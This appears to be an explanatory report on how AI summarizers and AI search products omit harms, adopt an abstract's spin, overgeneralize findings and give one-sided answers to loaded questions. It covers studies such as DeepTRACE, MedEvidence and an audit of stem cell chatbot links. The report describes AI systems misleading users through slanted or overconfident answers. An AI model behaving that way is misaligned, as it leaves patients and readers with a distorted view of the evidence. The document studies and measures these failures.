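The younger participants did slightly worse on the supplement than on the placebo. The supplement might help only older people, but chance could also explain the difference. The clinic result could also be due to chance. If the supplement had no effect and the eight secondary outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would significantly favour it is 1 − 0.975⁸, or about 18%.

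The dizziness doesn't affect whether the supplement lowers blood pressure, but it made 12 more people in every 100 stop taking it, which could decide whether a patient should try it.

### When the abstract is already slanted

A paper can contain the same omissions before any AI system reads it. Medical researchers call this "spin", meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's primary outcome was not statistically significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer. Twelve emphasized secondary outcomes and six emphasized subgroups. Estimates vary, partly because it can be hard to tell spin from a balanced account, as *Large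 Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out.

Abstracts often omit harms too. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found that 144 of 160 abstracts did not mention adverse events. Some of those trials may have had none, but a model can't determine this from the abstract alone.

Such a model may also miss the authors' caution. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used the open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made the weakest claim on average. Thelwall did not test whether summaries written from abstracts are overconfident, and the ratings all came from one model. Reading the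 full text won't always help, since 27% of biomedical papers don't discuss limitations, according to a figure cited in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026).

Yun and colleagues tested whether models adopt an abstract's slant. They used abstracts of 30 cancer trials that had missed their primary outcomes, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the slant. They replaced the treatment names with generic labels so that models could not rely on a drug's reputation. Twenty-two models rated how beneficial each treatment would be, from 0 to 10. On average, they rated treatments 3.38 points higher when given the slanted abstract than when given the neutral one. In an earlier study of the same abstracts, the difference for human experts was 0.71 points.

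Some difference may be reasonable because the two versions didn't always contain the same information. In one pair, the neutral version added figures for deaths and for time until the treatment failed and dropped a comparison that slightly favoured the treatment. So the comparison with experts is more informative than the 3.38 alone.

One pair of abstracts shows how emphasizing a subgroup can change a model's rating of a benefit. The trial tested whether an extra procedure helped doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. The slanted abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the detection rate was 14.4% with the procedure and 11.4% without it. The neutral version reported rates for all women in the trial, 21.8% with the procedure and 19.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 based on the slanted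 version and 3 based on the neutral one.

The models could often recognize spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67% (guessing would give 50%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even models that scored above 80% were swayed more by spin than the experts were. When Yun and colleagues told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14. Models also did better in Cattan and colleagues' test of conflicting search results when the prompt told them to look for the problem.

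The slant also carried over into summaries. Each model rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the treatments from these rewrites alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract was slanted. No lay readers rated the summaries, and the experiment can't show whether the models strengthened the slant or just preserved it.

All of these models are now old. The effect was also smaller on 150 pairs from other areas of medicine, with an average difference of 1.99 points. However, GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in those pairs and may have left some spin in.

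### When the summary claims more than the paper does

A summary can also omit the conditions attached to a finding. One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. That conclusion left out the doses, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index.

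*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

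| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy backfired for most models. Across the abstract summaries, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so other instructions might work better. None of the three Claude models produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts.

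They also compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the model summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might be smaller if the model summaries were compared with press releases or other writing that tries to attract attention.

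These figures don't show how often readers would be misled. One summary counted as an overgeneralization because it said that bariatric surgery "is associated" with a lower risk of cancer, where the abstract said "was associated". Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the change in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the authors' wording as the standard and didn't judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim.

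Their models date from early 2025 or before, but later models show signs of the same tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred broad, unquantified statements for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and tested whether models would report that nobody had yet studied them. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models' answers made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems judged questions to be unstudied more often than they reported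 it, by 30 to 90 percentage points.

The models recognized most of these overstatements when they checked the papers' full texts separately. Zyskind then built each answer from the model's own judgement and these separate checks, which raised Astra's plain reporting from 8% to 95%. The test covered what a set of papers leaves unanswered, so it doesn't give a rate for summaries of a single paper. But it suggests that greater capability won't solve the problem. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to judge the questions more accurately but also to have larger reporting gaps.

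### Omissions in the microbial oncogenesis study

A high count of omissions can look worse than it is. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. The researchers ran the models in November 2025 and compared 75 free-text answers from each with experts' answers.

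Between 64 and 68 of each model's answers left out something the experts had included. Inventions and distortions were much rarer, with none from the two larger models, two from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. (Physicians gave similar feedback on AI summaries of patient charts in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where they reported missing information more often than invented information.)

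However, Kokkas and colleagues combined three experts' answers into one reference answer, so a model's answer counted as incomplete if it left out a point that only one expert had made. The experts often focused on different points, and 51 to 62 of each model's answers added accurate information that none of the experts had mentioned. Most of the omissions reflected such differences in emphasis.

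Omissions about methods were more serious. The models often didn't comment on sample size or the country where a study took place, and they were less likely than experts to mention possible errors. Whether such an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking whether the results apply in Africa needs to know the country, while someone asking whether researchers found the virus in tumours may not. A small sample matters most if the answer presents the study as strong evidence, or treats a failure to find the virus as proof that it wasn't there.

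The models also struggled to find contradictions within a paper. A human evaluator had identified 13. With the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one and the other two models found none. With only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. (Technical problems prevented this second test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Kokkas and colleagues attribute the failures to limits on how much text the models can take in, but they chose models that could accept a whole paper. It seems more likely that the models overlooked details in a long text and the researchers made the task easier by selecting the passages. Most of the contradictions had little effect on a paper's reliability, so missing them would rarely change a reader's conclusion.

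The questionnaire also included specific questions about limitations and errors. An ordinary request for a summary doesn't, so it may lead to more omissions of this kind.

### Few tests look for missing harms

Recent tests of trial summaries provide little evidence on how often models leave out harms. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries from the registry records of 200 trials. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3, where 3 is best. They averaged 2.71 for avoiding selective reporting, so at least 71% must have scored 3, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. However, the records had no field for adverse events, so the ratings are little evidence of whether models drop harms that they have seen.

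Other tests mostly check what a summary contains. The developers of *Trial Files*, which summarizes trials for clinicians, checked 30 summaries for false or unsupported statements about seven features, including the sample size and the primary outcome but not harms or limitations. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of machine-learning papers' contributions against the papers, and found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reported considerable faithfulness and relevance in summaries of cancer research. The invented summary of the supplement trial would do well on measures like these, because the abstract supports both of its sentences.

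A checklist of what a summary should contain would be more useful. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, includes harms. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* describes an earlier study in which GPT wrote abstracts from full trial reports. Reviewers found the GPT abstracts more readable than the originals, but the GPT abstracts met fewer of the checklist's requirements. That result doesn't show whether the missing items included harms.

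Software can also check whether a paper reports the outcome its researchers originally planned to measure. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) used language models to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same outcome. The models were right in 90% of 2,496 test cases, and fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older and smaller language model, did better. A similar comparison could flag the supplement summary for reporting clinic blood pressure instead of the 24-hour average, but noticing that the summary left out dizziness would require a separate check of the trial's harms.

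## What tests of medical and scientific answers have found

Omissions are harder to detect in an answer about a whole subject than in a summary of one paper, because someone first has to find the studies the answer should have mentioned. Researchers have tried searching the literature for each claim in an answer, and comparing a model's conclusion with that of a published review.

### Checking claims against the literature

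Huang and colleagues built an agent called DeepFact-Eval that checks individual sentences from AI-written research reports. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, then writes several search queries about that sentence. A language model summarizes the documents Google returns, and the agent asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If there still isn't enough evidence, the agent can search a second time before it gives a verdict.

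One kind of test counts a sentence in a report as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. The page that the report cited gets no special treatment. A support check instead compares each claim with the sources cited for it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, scores how well each cited source supports its claim, then gives the report's average score and the share of claim-source pairs that show full support. Studies that the report doesn't cite affect neither figure.

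The table shows the result each kind of check would give for three sentences about the supplement, assuming the wider search finds all 12 trials.

| Sentence in the answer | Checked against the cited papers | Checked against the literature |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplement lowers blood pressure", citing the three favourable trials | Supported | Contradicted |
| "Three trials found that the supplement lowered blood pressure", citing the same trials | Supported | Supported |
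| "Most trials found no reduction", citing one failed trial | Partly supported at best | Supported |

The last row shows that a support check can penalize the most informative of the three sentences. The middle row is a problem for the wider check too, because its sentence is true and no paper contradicts it. An answer made up of such sentences could pass Huang and colleagues' check and still be one-sided, because the agent judges each sentence separately and uses the rest of the report only for context.

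*CompareDR* (2026) combines the two checks. Its prompt asks a model for one verdict on whether the original citation backs a claim and another on whether all the supplied evidence does. If the first verdict is "supported" and the second is "contradicted", the report may have cited selectively. However, the model is allowed to use only the passages it receives, so if the nine failed trials are missing from them, both verdicts would favour the supplement.

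### How often the claims failed

Huang and colleagues' test set contains 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health, education and environmental engineering. The reports came from OpenAI's deep research product (running o3), Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an open system (Qwen-32B), all of which are now old. The team planted errors in 120 of the sentences. Of the other 501, 27.0% (about 135) were unsupported.

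The figure is probably too high for an average report, because the team deliberately picked more claims that were central to a report's argument and more that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. If flagged claims were three times as likely to enter the sample, and the flags were always right, a sample with 27% unsupported claims would come from reports in which about 11% of claims were unsupported.

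The 27% also covers many faults besides omission. One report said that a trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills, but it cited a press release that didn't mention the trial. Checking whether the source supports the claim would catch that error. Another report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions, although recent reviews still widely recognized other methods as the state of the art. This second error is closer to a one-sided claim, and only someone who looked at the reviews would notice it.

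The team's list of error types includes two kinds of cherry-picking. "Omitted counter-evidence" is an error in collecting evidence, such as citing a trial but not a larger meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies) that contradicts it. "Cherry-picked synthesis" is an error in analysis, selecting supportive evidence and omitting stronger evidence against it. The distinction is useful because it roughly separates search failures from writing failures. But Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 135 claims fell into either category, or a separate failure rate for claims with citations.

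The agent also makes mistakes. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 83.4% of the time when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5. Four older fact-checking programs, which mostly judge claims from short search excerpts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. With GPT-4.1, the agent cost about $1.16 per claim, so checking a 200-claim report would cost over $200.

### Claims that pass one check and fail the other

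The best example of a claim that its source supports but other evidence undermines comes from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts, rather than from an AI-written report. Huang and colleagues also tested their agent on this collection. One claim was that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports this, reporting that current users had 0.83 times the risk of non-users. The agent rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease with longer use.

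The newer studies may not refute the claim. The older work looked at serious acute events, while the newer work included conditions such as high blood pressure and arterial disease, so the findings could both be true. Still, an answer to "Are ADHD drugs safe for the heart?" that cited only the older study would omit the evidence that matters most to someone who expects to take the drugs for years. The example doesn't show at what point an AI system would lose that evidence, because no AI system chose the abstract.

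A second example does come from an AI-written report, on how to evaluate long texts. The report said that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models for this, and cited a paper that says an earlier study proposed one. But the earlier study used existing language models as judges and did not train a reward model. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper supported it, and a human had to find the error.

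This is a smaller fault than omitting nine trials, because the report only repeated another paper's mistake. Readers can't tell from the finished report whether the research agent opened the earlier study.

### Giving models the same studies as the reviewers

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for such reviews. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and works out what they show together. The researchers gave the models the studies behind each answer, so the models did not have to search for them. The test, called MedEvidence, includes the full text of 114 of its 329 papers and only the abstracts of the rest.

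Each question is about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model can also choose "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". One question compares a heart procedure called transcatheter device closure with medical therapy for preventing stroke. The review's answer, based on three studies, is that there is no difference.

DeepSeek V3 did best, but it matched the reviews only 62.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 56.35% to 68.45%). Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently better, and training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

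The models had the studies in their prompts, so a failed search can't explain the wrong answers. Polzak and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of scepticism towards low-quality findings. Accuracy was higher when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. The test format may account for some of this pattern. "Uncertain effect" is more often the right answer when the evidence is weak, so a model that tends to avoid that option would do badly on weak evidence however it read the studies.

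Accuracy also rose with the share of studies that agreed with the review. For the supplement, that share would be nine of 12, or 75%. But the team's measure of agreement probably exaggerates the trend. They gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. A study that DeepSeek misread could therefore count as disagreeing, and a question with hard-to-read studies would get both a low agreement score and more wrong answers.

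Low agreement can also be genuine, because a review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies reaches alone. Suppose four equally large trials of another drug each find that it lowers blood pressure by 2.0 mmHg, with a standard error of 1.2. Each trial's 95% confidence interval is

2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.2, or −0.35 to 4.35

so none of them shows a clear effect. Combining the four trials halves the standard error to 0.6, and the interval becomes

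2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.6, or 0.82 to 3.18

The combined evidence shows an effect. A model that tallied each trial's conclusion would count four inconclusive trials and probably give the wrong answer, even though it had left nothing out.

For this reason, a wrong answer on MedEvidence isn't proof of cherry-picking. The model may have misread a number, given a poor trial too much weight or relied on only two of five studies, and researchers can't tell which from the option it picks. They could find out by removing studies one at a time and checking whether the answer changes. If a model gave the same answer about the supplement with and without the nine failed trials, it evidently wouldn't be using them.

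The test is also easier than real work in one respect. The team kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the review's own analysis. In practice, abstracts often lack the relevant numbers.

### Following medical evidence from search to answer

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, evaluated the search for sources and the writing of answers separately. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing examination, each with and without retrieval. For the answers with retrieval, the medical retriever MedCPT supplied 16 passages per question from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then judged the passages and the answers.

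Every question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these. About 22% of the passages, or roughly 3.5 out of 16, were relevant. The 16 passages together covered 33% of the must-have statements overall, and only 26% for the examination questions.

The models then made poor use of the passages they had. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. Given about 3.5 relevant passages, GPT-4o would therefore cite between one and two and Llama about one. The share of must-have statements covered fell by nearly 10% (apparently percentage points) at this stage.

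So the search lost far more of the required facts than the writing did. Two-thirds were missing from the 16 passages given to the generator, which left out perhaps another tenth. The experts' labels don't show whether the missing facts were absent from the collection or just ranked too low. A fact missing from the passages could still appear in the answer, because a model can supply it from memory. Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. Judged as whole answers, GPT-4o's were factually correct up to 6% less often with retrieval than without it, and Llama's completeness fell by more than 5% when the experts scored individual statements.

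These figures depend on the expected answer, so they do not measure how often counter-evidence is lost. If the required statement were "the supplement lowers blood pressure", the nine failed trials would all count as irrelevant, and a model could raise its precision by ignoring them. If it were "most trials found no reduction", the favourable trials would be irrelevant instead. The TREC results do not depend on the expected answer in this way, because that task asked separately for contradicting papers.

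Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the queries. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by 12% on one set of medical questions and 8.2% on a harder set, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. These were exam-style questions, where discarding passages that don't help reach the expected answer usually does no harm. On a disputed question, a filter that kept only passages supporting the likely answer would produce one-sided evidence. A better filter would keep every relevant passage, whichever answer it supports.

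### Chatbots on stem cell treatment

Patients mostly use finished chatbot products, and outsiders can see only the answers and links that these products return. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study led by Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences. His team asked six chatbots about stem cell treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links, about nine per query.

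Businesses selling treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4% of the links. Their share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of all links, and government and other public bodies for 3.7%.

Clinic pages are likely to leave out the evidence against their own treatments. According to the study, the websites of clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments have exaggerated how well the treatments work and played down safety concerns. Snyder says that much more research is needed before anyone can confirm benefits for these three conditions. A parent who asks whether stem cells are good for autism and receives a confident answer linked to a clinic may therefore not learn that nobody has shown that the treatment works.

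But the team's figures describe who published the sources, not what the answers said about them, so we can't treat 23.4% as the share of one-sided answers. A chatbot might link to a clinic while warning that its claims are unproven, or link to a university page that mentions only one promising early trial. However, stem cells were one of the weaker topics in an audit of five chatbots' health answers from February 2025, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

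The chatbots differed enormously on the same subject, so the contents of the web can't fully explain why better evidence was missing. Each product's search, or how it chooses among results, must matter too, but it's impossible to tell which from the links alone.

The web itself also seems to contribute. Of the links to businesses, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a different therapy for autistic people that nobody had asked about. Snyder's team believes these clinics created pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches. If so, the problem starts before pages are ranked, because businesses are adding pages that compete with research for the top results.

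The wording of the questions may have made the results worse, since a question such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" probably favours advertisements. People seem likely to ask such questions, so they are a fair test of what users see, but they don't show how much the wording contributed. The results also identify the systems only by product name, and companies often change the models used in their products.

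### America.gov on vaccines

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The next day, Céline Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent, published the results of asking it 37 health questions in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). She notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

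One of her cases concerned the hepatitis B vaccine. The chatbot's answer followed the newest CDC page and did not mention a court order from March. A reader who wants to know the official position would need both, because the order affects that position. The order would not count as counter-evidence in a pool of medical studies, though, because it isn't a research finding about whether the vaccine works.

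We don't know which step left out the order. The government may have excluded court documents from the collection, the search may have missed the order, or the generator may have received it and omitted it.

On vaccines and autism, the chatbot quoted both versions of the official statement, so the omission doesn't seem to reflect a general rule against reporting disagreement. The two answers might differ because only one set of search results contained the conflict, but this is a guess.

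Restricting a chatbot to government pages would keep out the clinics that featured heavily in Snyder's study, but it would also make the answers depend heavily on one publisher. If an agency's page is wrong or leaves out important trials, the chatbot can correct it only from another official page. A tester therefore has to choose between the government's pages and the medical literature as the evidence pool.

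Gounder's cases show that particular failures happened, but 37 questions chosen by one physician can't show how often the chatbot fails on the questions people usually ask. The product can also change quickly. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that on launch day the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments that found too little fraud to change the outcome. A day later, when asked the same question, it said it did not comment on past elections. It was unclear whether the administration had changed its settings. Anyone who repeated Gounder's questions now and got a different answer about hepatitis B couldn't tell whether the chatbot had found the court order, had different instructions or was running on a different model.

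## What audits of AI search found on debated questions

Researchers can compare a medical answer with a published review, but many debated questions have no such standard. Trials could not settle whether zoos should exist, for example, because people disagree about values as well as facts. Researchers who audit AI search have therefore used a simpler test of whether an answer mentions any argument on the other side.

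### What users noticed about loaded questions

In a study with 21 participants, Venkit and colleagues spent 40 minutes of each session on debated subjects. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on controversial issues. If a participant had an opinion about a statement, the researchers wrote a question that favoured one side, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" They alternated between questions that matched the participant's view and ones that opposed it. Each participant put the questions to Google and to one of three answer engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com's YouChat).

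Nineteen participants said the engines left out viewpoints, and 16 said the engines sounded overconfident. One felt that the engine was conforming to the question even though its sources "actually spoke about all the negatives and positives". If so, the engine retrieved the opposing arguments but left them out of its answer. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, quotes another participant who complained that "it's not arguing with you".

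Participants checked sources least when the question matched their own opinion, clicking on an average of 0.48 sources, compared with 1.72 when the question opposed their view. People who ask a question that fits their opinion may therefore get an answer slanted the same way and be less likely to open a page that would correct it. Participants knew researchers were watching, so they may have checked more sources than they would at home.

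People may also put more loaded questions to a chatbot than to a search engine. In experiments for *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that participants' queries leaned more towards their own views when they used a conversational system built on a language model than when they used a search engine. The queries leaned further when the system favoured the participants' opinions. Venkit and colleagues' study can't confirm this, because the researchers wrote the debate questions themselves.

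### Eight measures of an answer

The team then turned the participants' complaints into an automated audit, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026). The audit used 303 questions from the earlier sessions, 168 on debated subjects and 135 from the participants' fields of expertise. Its software entered each question on the products' public websites and collected the answer, its citations and the sources it listed.

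A language model splits each answer into statements and marks those that help answer the question. For debate questions, it also labels each statement as agreeing with the opinion in the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. The software then builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it.

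To see what the eight measures can detect, suppose someone asks "Why should people take the supplement?" and the answer is three statements, each reporting one of the favourable trials and citing its paper.

| Measure | What it counts | Score for the supplement answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers without at least one statement on each side | One-sided |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers with the highest of five confidence ratings | Depends on the tone |
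| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help to answer the question | 100% |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the answer never cites | 0% |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 0% |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support the statements | 100% |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that point to a supporting source | 100% |
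| Citation thoroughness | Share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes | 100% |

The answer gets a perfect score on the last six measures, so only the first can detect the missing trials. But adding "some trials found no reduction" would be enough to stop the answer from counting as one-sided, even though the reader still wouldn't know that nine of 12 trials had failed. The definition can also be too strict, because it counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided.

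### How well the judge agreed with people

Two people rated the confidence of 100 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 with the model's. On 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement, the correlation was 0.62. If half of those statements were supported, the people and the model would have agreed on about 81% of them.

Venkit and colleagues report no such comparison for the labels that decide whether an answer is one-sided. The two correlations may also have been measured with an older judge. DeepTRACE mostly used GPT-5, but Venkit and colleagues had already reported the same figures in 2024, when the judge was GPT-4o.

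Labelling mistakes would affect long answers most, because an answer needs only one opposing statement to pass. If the judge mislabelled 1% of agreeing statements as opposing, a completely one-sided answer of 10 statements would pass about 10% of the time, and one of 142 statements about 76% of the time. This mistake seems to be rare, because the judge found no opposing statement in more than half of the answers from GPT-5's search agent, which averaged 142 statements across all questions. The opposite mistake, failing to recognize an opposing statement, would make the products look more one-sided than they are.

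### One-sidedness in each product

The table groups the products by whether they ran an ordinary AI search or a longer research process. The source and statement counts are averages per answer.

| Product | Sources | Statements | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI search engines** | | | | |
| You.com | 3.5 | 13.9 | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| Bing Chat | 4.0 | 10.5 | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| Perplexity | 3.4 | 18.8 | 83.4% | 81.6% |
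| GPT-4.5 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| **Search agents** | | | | |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 39.1 | 0.0% | not reported |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
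| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% |

For most of these products, the judge found no argument for the other side in at least half of the answers to loaded questions. Bing Chat was just below half, at 48.7%. The only clear exception was ARI, a second research agent from You.com, which had no one-sided answers. Venkit and colleagues don't explain this result, and they exclude it from the range they give for agents, 54.7% to 94.8%. If it is right, a product can respond to a loaded question without adopting its slant. But ARI's answers were still badly sourced, since only 39% of its citations pointed to a page that supported the statement.

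Some of the other figures look wrong. GPT-5 Deep Research scored exactly 87.5% for relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness, three quite different measures. Its share of unsupported statements was 12.5%, so its relevant and unsupported shares add up to exactly 100%. ARI's do too, although nothing in the definitions requires this. These coincidences suggest a mistake in the calculations or the table. They don't involve the one-sidedness figures, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the audit.

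### Were the search agents better?

Agents were not consistently less one-sided than search engines. The best comparison is GPT-5, which the audit tested both as a search engine and as an agent. Its rate of one-sided answers was 15 percentage points lower as an agent, with a margin of error of about 10 points if all 168 answers were available in each mode. Perplexity's rate was 20 points lower in its research mode. But the rate was 11.5 points higher in You.com's ordinary research mode than in its search engine, and 46 points higher in Microsoft's Think Deeper than in Bing Chat.

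The last three comparisons also mix products from different years. Venkit and colleagues date their results August 27, 2025, but their figures for You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity as search engines are identical to those in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, which describes the products as they were in August 2024. The team therefore appears to have tested the agents a year later than the search engines, possibly with a different judge.

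This matters most for overconfidence, on which the agents seem much better. No agent had an overconfidence rate above 20%, while Perplexity's search engine reached 81.6% and GPT-4.5 70.7%. Venkit and colleagues treat careful language as a strength of deep research. But GPT-5's rate was 16.4% in ordinary web search and 15.2% as an agent. Nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4.5 came without switching to an agent, so the newer model or a change of judge more likely explains it.

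Even that small difference arose because GPT-5 gave fewer one-sided answers in agent mode. About 28% of its one-sided answers got the top confidence rating in agent mode (15.2/54.7), compared with 24% in search mode (16.4/69.7). Cautious wording also only partly fixes the problem. An answer that says the supplement "may" lower blood pressure is less misleading than one that says it does, but the reader still doesn't learn about the failed trials.

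### Longer answers and more citations

Longer answers were not noticeably more balanced. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity wrote the longest answers of the three engines and was the most one-sided. Across the 11 products in the later table, the rank correlation between the number of statements and the one-sidedness rate is about −0.1, or almost no relationship.

Listing more sources may make answers slightly less one-sided. The rank correlation between the number of sources and the one-sidedness rate is about −0.5, but it shrinks to −0.3 without ARI, and with so few products either figure could be due to chance. You.com's research mode listed 16 times as many sources as its search engine but was still more one-sided. It left about two-thirds of those sources uncited, so many of them may have contributed nothing to the answer.

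GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements and 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 citations per report, so a lack of space can't explain why so many of them included no opposing argument. The model may have searched only for reasons on one side, or it may have written only what the question asked for.

### When a one-sided reply follows the request

The question "Why should we ban bottled water?" is a request for reasons to ban it. A list of those reasons would suit a student preparing one side of a debate, who might find the opposing arguments distracting. Someone deciding how to vote on a ban could ask the same question and need both sides. An AI system can't determine from the wording alone which person is asking.

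The user study doesn't settle what kind of answer people want to a loaded question. Participants often wanted to hear the other side, but they hadn't chosen the wording, and many of the questions were slanted against their views. People who write their own loaded questions may be happier with a one-sided answer. They may also not realize their questions are loaded, since few people in Leung and Urminsky's study said they had slanted a search on purpose.

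A one-sided reply is easier to defend if it is clearly labelled. Wording such as "Here are the main arguments for a ban; opponents dispute several of them" gives the student what they asked for and lets the voter know there is more to read. The reply is misleading when it presents one side's case as the answer to whether the policy is a good idea.

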